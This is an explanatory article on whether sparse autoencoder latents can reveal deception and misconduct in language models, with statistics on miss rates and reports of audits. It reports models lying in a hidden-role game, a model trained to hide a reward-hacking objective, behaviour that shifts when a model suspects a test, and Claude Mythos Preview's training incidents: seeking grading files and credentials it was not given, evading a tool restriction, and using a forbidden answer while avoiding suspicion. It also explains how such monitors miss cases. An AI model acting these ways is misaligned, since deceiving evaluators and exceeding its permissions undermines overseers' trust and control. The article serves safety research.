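This condition must hold for every $z$ that uses only the latents active on some pair of inputs, with positive or negative values, so no combination of these latents may come close to cancelling out. The Tower Bridge dictionary fails the condition, because 3 units of London plus 4 of bridges minus 5 of Tower Bridge gives zero, although $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is 50.

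The reconstruction error must also be low, the data must be dense enough, and concepts must occur in varied combinations. If two concepts always appear together, the activations contain no information that could distinguish them. Rare concepts are likely to be the hardest to identify because a sample contains few examples of them.

Nelson and colleagues used this analysis to modify the TopK design, and their versions were more stable and had lower error. But their definition compares runs only with each other, so two runs that omit the same concept can agree perfectly. They point out that agreement between runs is necessary for recovering a model's true concepts, and that nobody can check recovery directly without knowing those concepts.

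Researchers can increase agreement between runs by selecting for it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most likely to recur, and trained it briefly. The result was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and reconstructed activations almost as well. However, this selection cannot add a concept that every run missed.

### Concepts that curve

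Some concepts vary continuously and do not fit on a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B sets of texts that differed mainly in one thing, such as the day, the temperature or a colour. The activations for each set lay along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold, with similar values close together. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the model appears to use the shape.

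A dictionary can represent a loop, such as the days of the week, in two ways. A few latents can span the plane that contains the loop and fire in different proportions around it, or many latents can each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs tend to mix the two, with several redundant latents for some stretches. The reconstruction can be accurate even if no single latent stands for the day of the week. Someone checking the latents one at a time would then see only fragments of the concept.

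Two runs can also learn different latents when a concept is curved. Suppose one run places three latents at equal distances around a circle, and a second run places its three halfway between them. Each latent is then 60° from its nearest counterpart, and the cosine of 0.5 is too low to count as a match. The dictionaries share no latents, although they cover the circle equally well.

A greater worry for enumeration is that curved concepts could use up most of a dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how to divide $N$ latents among concepts. If concept $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and gets $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

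$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on concept $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents. For an ordinary concept, one latent is enough and more do not help. Total loss is then lowest when each of the $N$ most common concepts has one latent, which fits the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet. For a curved concept, each extra latent makes the tiles finer and lowers the loss a little more. If the concept is common, this small reduction can be larger than the reduction from giving a rare concept its first latent.

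Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only in proportion to

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary 1,000 times larger has latents for only about 158 times as many concepts. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which only the most common concept was curved. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million latents represented the curved one.

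The researchers do not know whether this happens in real dictionaries. If concept frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, $\alpha$ would be zero and coverage would not stall this way. The shape of the concepts also matters. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. If real concepts vary similarly in strength, they may not use up many latents.

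### A dictionary with low error and high agreement

Suppose a dictionary explained 99.9% of the variance in a model's activations and shared 99% of its latents with every retrained copy. The low error would rule out some large omissions, because a missing concept that was both common and strongly represented would leave more than 0.1% of the variance unexplained. The high agreement would show that the latents depend on the activations and the training method, and very little on the initial weights. But the dictionary could still lack a concept that occurs on one token in a billion, because omitting it would add almost nothing to the average error. Every retrained copy could omit it for the same reason.

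Measuring the error on chosen texts would be more informative than averaging it over all text. Leask and colleagues found the gap at "make sure" by comparing the error on text where that latent fires with the error on other text. Researchers could make the same comparison with texts known to contain a dangerous concept. A clearly higher error on those texts would suggest that the dictionary leaves out something they share, though perhaps not the concept itself. A normal error would be weaker evidence of coverage, because several general latents can reconstruct the activation even if none tracks the concept.

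## When the behaviour is known and the latent stays silent

If researchers have texts known to contain a concept, they can test how reliably silent latents indicate that the concept is absent. They run the model on these texts and measure the miss rate, which is the share on which none of the concept's latents fires. They can also run it on texts without the concept to measure the false-alarm rate, the share on which at least one of those latents fires.

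Anyone can check whether a word begins with S, but it is harder to be certain that a model is lying. To establish that it is, researchers usually have to give the model the truth and a reason to say something else.

### How much silence should change the estimate

Let $p$ be the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks at the latent, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The latent is silent with the concept present with probability $pm$, and silent with the concept absent with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. Bayes' rule then gives

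$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}, \qquad P(\text{present} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a model lies in 10% of its answers to some kind of question, and a latent for lying misses 70% of the lies and fires on 5% of the honest answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the latent is silent on 70 of the 100 lies and 855 of the 900 honest answers. Lies therefore make up 70 of the 925 silent cases, or 7.6%. The latent fires on 30 lies and 45 honest answers, so 40% of the answers it fires on are lies.

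The table shows how the result changes with the two error rates, starting from the same 10%.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a lie if the latent is silent | Chance of a lie if it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 7.6% | 40% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 97% |
| 15% | 5% | 1.7% | 65% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% | 69% |

Cutting a latent's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% makes its firing almost conclusive evidence but barely changes how strong its silence is as evidence. Most of the evidence for well-known latents concerns specificity, so it supports conclusions from firing. Conclusions from silence depend on the miss rate, and showing that it is low takes many examples. By the rule of three, a researcher would need about 300 known lies with no misses to conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

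Monitoring several latents at once may help. If 13 latents each missed 70% of lies, independently of one another, only about 1% of lies would activate none of them. But if each also fired on 5% of honest answers, again independently, about half of honest answers would activate at least one. Latents with similar labels may also miss the same lies for the same reason, in which case the extra latents add little.

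### Why a general latent skips specific cases

Absorption, which kept the London latent from firing in the Tower Bridge example, is the best understood reason that a latent fails to fire on its concept. Suppose a model uses the direction (1, 0) for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word "short". The activation is (1, 0) on "snake" and (1, 1) on "short", which also starts with S. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. Both fire at 1 on "short", so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the sparsity penalty is 0.2.

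A second dictionary keeps the "starts with S" direction but changes the "short" direction to (0.71, 0.71). The "short" latent can now reconstruct "short" on its own by firing at 1.41, with a penalty of 0.14. The "starts with S" latent must then be zero on "short". An encoder can do this by subtracting the second entry from the first, which gives 1 on "snake" and 0 on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct the two words perfectly, but the second has the lower loss, so training favours a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short".

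The second dictionary works only because "short" always starts with S. If the activation (0, 1) could occur, this dictionary would reconstruct it as (1, 1), and the error would add more to the loss than the sparsity removes.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and first produced it in artificial data. They trained an SAE with four latents on activations built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made a single change, so that the second direction occurred only with the first. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second direction was present, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two directions. The first direction was present in 25% of the activations and the second in 5%, so the first latent missed about 20% of the activations that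 contained its direction.

In the language model Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 of one public dictionary looks like a detector for words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fires there instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that of a linear probe trained to recognise the first letter S, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other words, so it contributes about as much of the probe's direction.

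An intervention confirmed that the model uses this contribution. When the researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short", removing latent 1085 reduced its preference for S far more than removing any other latent. The large effect disappeared when they repeated the test after taking the probe's direction out of latent 1085. Someone who looked only at latent 6510 would have concluded that the model was not representing the first letter of "short", even though it could spell the word.

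Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is by looking for words that the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for the letter fired. They counted a case as absorption only if one other latent had a clearly dominant effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. They consider it an underestimate because it leaves out cases where several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent still fires weakly.

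Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it. In less sparse dictionaries, first-letter latents tended to miss fewer words but fire on more words that started with other letters. No dictionary's first-letter latents performed as well as the probes.

Splitting is easier to deal with than absorption, which leaves gaps that a latent's label does not predict. One dictionary has separate latents for lowercase and capital L, and a researcher who watches both misses nothing. A general latent for deception could have gaps from absorption if the dictionary also has latents for bluffing at cards or falsifying accounts, though the measurements cover only first letters.

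### Other ways to stay at zero

Absorption needs one concept to imply another. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied silent latents in a small artificial model in which no feature implied another. The model compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. In a well-trained SAE, each of the 22 had a latent with a closely matching direction, but two of those latents never fired when their feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of 22 never fired.

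Some of these failures come from pairs of features that point in opposite directions along the same line. The usual matching score ignores sign, so one latent can count as a match for both. When the second feature is present, the latent's value before the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. Steering with the latent can still change the second feature, because steering can move the activation either way along the line. A latent that steers successfully may therefore still not fire when it should. In the badly trained SAE, other latents stayed silent because only a limited number could be active at once and others had higher values.

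Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public dictionary for GPT-2 and found close matches for only seven. One of the seven never fired on its concept. With so few matches, the result shows that the problem occurs in a real model but gives little idea of how common it is.

A latent can stop firing on a phrase when the phrase is translated. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated English texts containing "living room" from other texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64. When they had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one, a difference that the label "mentions of living rooms" doesn't convey.

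A latent's measured miss rate can be wrong because the test data is mislabelled. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent that seems to respond to ungrammatical sentences and appeared to make many mistakes on a standard dataset. Many sentences that it flagged but the dataset labelled grammatical were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the corrected labels more often than an ordinary probe did.

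### Fresh texts for each latent

These cases show that a good-looking latent can fail to fire when its concept is present, but they don't show how many latents do this. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, built a test that can run on thousands of latents. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. GPT-4.1-mini is not given a description of the latent, so a bad description cannot cause a low score.

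For Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries with about 65,000 latents had an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on their sparsity. Dictionaries with a million latents averaged 0.85 to 0.87. Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in all seven SAE designs compared, including Matryoshka, which was designed to work better at larger sizes.

Some highly interpretable latents had low sensitivity. In one dictionary of a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Each latent had only ten texts, so chance explains some of the 82. A latent that fires on 80% of such texts in general would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, but would almost never fire on two or fewer.

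To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a highly interpretable latent with passages that did activate it. They judged 79% of the failed texts to be indistinguishable from the real passages, compared with 83% of the real activating passages they were shown as a control.

Sensitivity is tested on new passages modelled on those where a latent already fires, whereas a miss rate covers every text that contains the concept. An average sensitivity of 0.86 therefore does not imply a miss rate of 14%. The "living room" latent could have perfect sensitivity, because GPT-4.1-mini would see only English passages and would probably write more English. Similarly, GPT-4.1-mini would have no particular reason to use "short" after seeing passages that activate the "starts with S" latent.

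The selection of latents probably also makes the dictionaries look better than they are. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from two million tokens, and latents that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of the sampled latents in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest. It was most likely to remove latents for rare or complicated concepts, including some that matter most for safety.

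### Lies in a game of hidden roles

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested latents on lies directly. They adapted a party game in which most players belong to one team and a hidden leader of the other team tries to win an election. The model plays the leader. It receives a made-up record of five rounds, and in the sixth the other players demand to know which team it is on. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. The model's instructions include its role, so if it names the wrong team, it is lying.

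All 38 models lied at least once, but at different rates. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials. The main version has teams called Liberals and Fascists, but the lying did not depend on this political theme. All six models tested on a version with snails and slugs also lied at least once.

The researchers then searched a public dictionary for Gemma 2 for latents whose labels mention deception, falsehood or manipulation. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one latent, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. It may not detect lying, because a game about hidden roles involves secrecy whether or not the player tells the truth.

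In a second experiment, they steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents chosen for labels related to deception, dishonesty, concealment and identity. The model lied whether they turned the latent labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" fully down or fully up. Turning down a banana latent with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering itself worked.

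There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. Turning up a latent for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up one for "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

The third experiment used latents without their labels. The researchers gave 149 prompts to a version of Llama 70B, each offering it a chance to trade on inside information, and compared the latent activations when it traded with those when it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters. In a parallel analysis with a smaller Llama model's dictionary, the latents that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data".

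DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that machine-made labels fail to identify strategic deception, and that patterns across many latents may be more useful. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the insider-trading task separates trading from refusing rather than lying from honesty, and the leading labels concern finance. DeLeeuw and colleagues also picked the latents with the largest differences from about 65,000, and a plot of the clusters does not measure how well those latents would classify new prompts.

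The researchers acknowledge many of the study's other limits and call the results preliminary. They had no computing budget, ran between two and 30 trials for most models, and lost some records when a website closed. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the game is weak evidence of how often models lie unprompted. That matters less for testing latents, which requires only that the lies be real. More seriously, the researchers report which latents were mostly inactive but not how often those latents fired on lies and on honest answers, so the results don't provide the $m$ and $f$ needed for Bayes' rule.

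### Why the deception latents were inactive

Several explanations fit the inactive latents, and they have different consequences for anyone who relies on a dictionary.

| Explanation | What further tests should find |
|---|---|
| Wrong label: the latent tracks something other than lying | It is inactive on most other lies too, or fires on honest texts about deception |
| Missing latent: the model represents the lie, but no latent tracks lying | A probe on the activations detects the lies, and no single latent does |
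| Silent latent: a latent tracks lying but skips these cases | It fires on most other kinds of lie, and a more specific latent may fire in its place |
| No representation of lying here: the model treats the claim as a move in a game | Probes that detect other lies fail on these |

Labels are wrong often enough to matter. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone searching the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. A good latent for lying could be missed in the same way.

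An accurate label can also mislead. We shouldn't expect a latent for "misinformation in news contexts" to fire when a player claims to be a Liberal. More generally, a latent that fires on deception as a topic, such as in a novel about a swindler, may be inactive while the model itself deceives someone.

The steering results are inconclusive, since turning down a latent may do little if it is already at zero during the lie. Deception latents in Llama 3.3 70B evidently affect some false answers, even if they do not control the lie in the game. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers steered two to four latents at a time from Goodfire's dictionary for this model, including one with the same "tactical deception" label. The model scored 0.44 on a truthfulness benchmark when they suppressed the latents and 0.20 when they amplified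 them. The difference between this result and the one in the game could come from the task, or from steering several latents at once.

### When a probe finds what the latents miss

Comparing the latents with a probe can show that a checklist is missing latents, and it is also the most useful way to distinguish between these explanations. If the probe detects the concept but the latents don't, the fault is in the dictionary or in the choice of latents.

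Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison in 2025. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some test prompts made a harmless request about harmful text, such as to repeat it in capital letters, so alarming words alone were not enough to identify harmful intent.

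A linear probe reached an AUROC above 0.999 on the new data. Classifiers that used a single latent were much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A classifier that used about 20 latents fitted those examples well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

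Part of the problem was that the original dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own conversations. Training them further on such conversations closed about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new ones. The dictionary had therefore discarded some relevant information that no choice of latents could recover.

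This is good evidence against treating one inactive latent as proof of harmless intent, but it does not prove that a particular latent is missing. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, which a probe can combine even if the model has no single direction for it. The dictionary could also have learned the right concepts badly, or represented accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, likewise found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

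The problem is not limited to harmful intent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary methods only 2.2% of the time on a random selection of their datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use latents from every token, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

Using the whole dictionary can make up for the weakness of individual latents. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 27B and found that probes on all the latents did about as well as probes on the ordinary activations. This supports the suggestion in *The Secret Agenda* that a dictionary can carry information about deception that its labelled latents do not reveal. But such a probe is a classifier over thousands of latents, so it does not give its user a single latent to monitor.

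Probes also miss some cases. Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on general examples of deception and tested it on four other kinds of lie by the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. The last column gives a rough ceiling from a second probe, trained on the same kind of lie as the test. This second probe used activations taken after a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive.

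| Kind of lie | Lies detected | AUROC | AUROC, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 91% | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Denying awareness of the user's gender | 8% | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a false answer to avoid helping with harm | 96% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 1% | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The probe missed 99% of the false denials of hazardous knowledge, although the ceiling suggests the information was available. Its AUROC of 0.14 means it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent lying, unless the probe's training data included lies of the same kind.

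The results also show that a miss rate measured on one kind of lie can be far too low for another. If a monitor misses 9% of lies about identity, its user might assume that it does equally well on lies about gender. With a 10% prior probability of a lie and a 5% false alarm rate, the user would conclude that silence lowers the chance of a lie to 1.0%. If the monitor actually misses 92% of lies about gender, the chance is still 9.7%.

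### Dictionaries as a way to find concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that comparisons with probes test dictionaries on the wrong task, which is detecting a concept the researcher has named in advance. Probes should be hard to beat at that task, because a dictionary's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a text than the activation it came from. A dictionary has the advantage when the researcher does not know which concept to look for. It supplies a list of candidates, and the researcher can pick out those that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.

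Latents helped reveal flaws in the datasets of two of the negative studies. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues used a punctuation latent to discover that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could also find this flaw by checking which tokens most strongly activated an ordinary probe, so the dictionary was convenient but not essential.

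Peng and colleagues do not rule out dictionaries for known concepts, and they cite newer work with better results, especially where cost matters. Their main argument supports searching a dictionary for unexpected concepts well, but it gives little support for inferring from a silent latent that a concept is absent, because a method can produce many useful discoveries and still miss most of the model's concepts.

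Sparse dictionaries and probes work better in sequence. Researchers can first look through the latents for concepts they did not expect, such as internal conflict in Claude 3 Sonnet. They can then collect texts with and without such a concept, measure how often its latent misses it, and train a probe if the latent misses it too often. If a concept does not turn up in the dictionary and nobody thinks to test for it, its miss rate stays unknown. This also limits what audits of released Claude models can conclude from latents that do not fire.

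## Audits that use latents to judge a model's safety

In an audit, unlike a test on known behaviour, the investigators do not know whether there is a problem to find. If they find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may have missed a problem. Researchers can check how well an audit works by running it on a model in which they have planted a problem.

### A hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025, which they called an auditing game. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and can favour features that people do not want. For example, the language model learned to recommend films or add needless decimal places to numbers. It also learned to conceal that it was exploiting these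 biases.

Three of the four teams identified the objective. The United Nations University gives sparse autoencoders much of the credit because they helped the teams connect the model's odd habits with training documents about the biases. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts more weight on the documents, since success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

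Both accounts can be true. A latent that fires on an odd answer is more useful to an auditor who can look up training documents on which it also fires. But the game does not show how much the dictionary contributed on its own. If the data made no difference, the team without it still had a 25% chance of being the one that failed. Measuring the dictionary's contribution would require comparing many teams that differ only in whether they have a dictionary.

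Marks and colleagues had also trained their dictionary on the altered model's own activations and data. An auditor may have only a dictionary trained before the problem arose. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested that case in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and trained the model not to disclose it under questioning. Automated interrogations almost never produced an admission, even when the interrogator already had a description of the objective.

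They then used a public dictionary for the original Llama model and examined the 20 latents most active at the start of the altered model's answers. One of these latents also fired on the planted documents about the biases and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, adding a decimal place or urging the user to vote.

In the original model, however, this latent fires mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who searched the labels for "hidden goal" would have missed it. The extra training seems to have given the latent a second use that its old label did not cover. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they had planted, and they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't know.

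### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used a dictionary to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. The *System Card* (2025), the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes the results. Anthropic believes this was the first such audit of a leading model.

The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely misbehave when they say this. Researchers can set aside the trials with such remarks, but this misses any trials in which the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Its good behaviour in those trials may not carry over to real use.

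The researchers trained a dictionary on the model's middle layer and compared latent activations early in post-training, the last stage of training, with those in the final model. They checked that the dictionary's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable between versions. Stable error and sparsity do not guarantee that every latent kept its meaning, as the Llama latent illustrates.

One set of scenarios consisted of honeypots, which give the model a chance to do something wrong for its own benefit. On these, the activation of a latent labelled "fake or suspicious content", which fires on false statements and invented terms, increased more than that of any other latent. The researchers measured its activation only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. On ordinary documents, latent activations barely changed.

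Some of the other increases are harder to interpret. On scenarios about financial crime, the largest increase was in a latent the researchers had labelled by hand as sexual roleplay.

To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, the researchers inhibited 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were latents related to fakes, fiction, simulations and similar ideas. The other four were differences between the model's activations on contrasting prompts, such as one that introduces a fictional scenario and one that introduces a real scenario.

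| Scenarios | Model mentions a test (no steering) | Misconduct (no steering) | Highest misconduct with one direction inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and inhibiting some of them led to misconduct. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength produced no misconduct. This control matters because any strong enough disturbance might make a model misbehave. In longer simulated conversations, inhibiting "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of worrying behaviour more than inhibiting random latents did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own.

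These results support the claim that there is a latent that tracks fake or suspicious content and is active on tests. They also support the causal claim that the model's restraint in some scenarios depends partly on such directions. Alternatively, the directions may mix the idea of a test with the idea of behaving well, so that inhibiting them weakens both. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it less likely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the latents refer to good or bad behaviour.

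The newer model's highest rates under steering did not exceed those of the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering, which were about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% on research sabotage. Evaluation awareness therefore accounts for only part of the newer model's improvement.

### A strong effect and a weak prediction

The researchers also examined whether the latents predict misconduct when nobody steers the model. They collected ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts. They used an earlier version of the model because the final version mentioned tests so often that too few other responses were left. Among responses that did not mention a test, four latents from the comparison predicted misconduct better than chance, but only weakly. Predictions from the prompts alone were weaker.

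A latent can strongly affect a model's behavior and still predict it poorly. Suppose a latent fires at the same strength on every prompt, and inhibiting it raises the rate of misconduct from 5% to 15%. Its activation cannot predict which responses will be bad, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

In the test that used only prompts, all ten responses to a prompt share the same prompt activations, so these can help predict which prompts lead to misconduct but not which of the ten responses will be bad. Steering may also push the activations beyond their natural range.

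Most of the variation in misconduct therefore remains unexplained, and so does the mechanism. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. A more worrying possibility is that the model behaves well to fool the evaluators. The researchers found no evidence of this, and they found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed during training. They add that the experiments were "far from airtight" and do not rule out this possibility.

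Their caution is justified even if the dictionary has a good latent for deception. The comparison measures changes, so it would miss a latent that was equally active in both versions. It also averages over tokens. If a latent newly fires at a strength of 20 on one token in 10,000, its average rises by only 0.002, and it would rank below a latent whose activation rises by 0.01 on every token.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

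In a later audit, Anthropic used latents to search training transcripts for misconduct that nobody had yet noticed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the method. Anthropic gave this model only to selected partners in April 2026.

The researchers first listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). They used an automated process to find latents for these concepts by contrasting prompts that contained a concept with prompts that didn't. They also added latents they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

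The auditors sampled transcripts at intervals during post-training and recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if a latent's maximum was above the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups in which a latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the audited model only reading about deception or writing fiction. After further filtering, people reviewed the most worrying groups.

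This process found real incidents. In one, the model searched for files about how its work would be graded while a latent for strategic manipulation was active. In another, it got around a restriction on its tools. In a third, it emptied some files because it had no tool to delete them, and a latent for guilt and shame fired. The missing tool was a mistake in the training scenario, and the model's solution was valid. Anthropic still worried that rewarding this solution could teach the model to ignore limits it represents as moral.

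The sorting steps are necessary because a percentile threshold produces many flags. If 50 latents each independently flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, together they flag $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, of those transcripts. The same threshold can also be too strict. Suppose the monitored transcripts resemble the calibration set, so that one latent flags about 1% of them, but 5% contain the misconduct it tracks. Even if every flag is correct, the latent misses about 80% of the cases.

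An unflagged transcript has therefore not been cleared. The misconduct may involve a concept that was not on the list, its latent may have stayed below the threshold, or the sorting may have removed it. For example, suppose the list covers 80% of incidents, the latents exceed the threshold in 50% of those, and the sorting keeps 90% of the ones they flag. The process then finds

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 36\%$$

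of the incidents in the sample and misses 64%. It also finds nothing in transcripts outside the sample.

Fixing the problems that latents reveal also makes a later clean result from the same latents weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic sometimes made such fixes, although it never used latent activations directly as a training signal. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits, latents reveal 60, and developers eliminate exactly those. The same latents will miss all 40 that remain, so their miss rate rises from 40% to 100%. Developers therefore need new test cases after each round of fixes.

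Latents were less useful for finding where misconduct came from. The causal effects of individual latents often changed during training, and the researchers struggled to trace changes in behaviour to changes in latent activations. They had some success with a much simpler method, searching the training data for phrases or commands from the misconduct. As in the auditing game, access to the training data was important.

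### Why amplifying a latent can suppress an act

When Templeton and colleagues amplified a latent for unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model wrote a program with a security hole. In Mythos Preview, amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" had the opposite effect. The researchers tested this latent on an episode in which the model had searched for credentials that nobody had given it. When they suppressed the latent, the model did not consider searching for credentials and pursued the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it moderately, the model often called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

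In some other episodes, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both a forbidden act and a negative judgement of it. A little amplification brings the act to mind, while more amplification also makes the judgement strong enough to trigger a refusal. These made-up figures show how the two effects could combine:

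| Latent | Model considers the act | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries out the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Left alone | 30% | 10% | 27% |
| Moderately amplified | 70% | 30% | 49% |
| Strongly amplified | 95% | 95% | 5% |

Anthropic found some support for this explanation when it compared the latent with directions for emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all negative and intense, with hatred, disgust and rage at the top. But the cosine similarity was only 0.13, so the latent doesn't closely match the direction for any of them.

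An auditor who tests only one steering strength could easily draw the wrong conclusion. In the table, comparing only strong amplification with no steering would suggest that the latent prevents misconduct, while testing only moderate amplification would suggest that it causes misconduct. Monitoring the latent's activity could also mislead, because a latent like this may be most active when the model is about to refuse.

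### An accident and a missing latent

In one episode Anthropic describes, the model was told not to read certain records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It used the answer without saying so and took steps to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was accidental.

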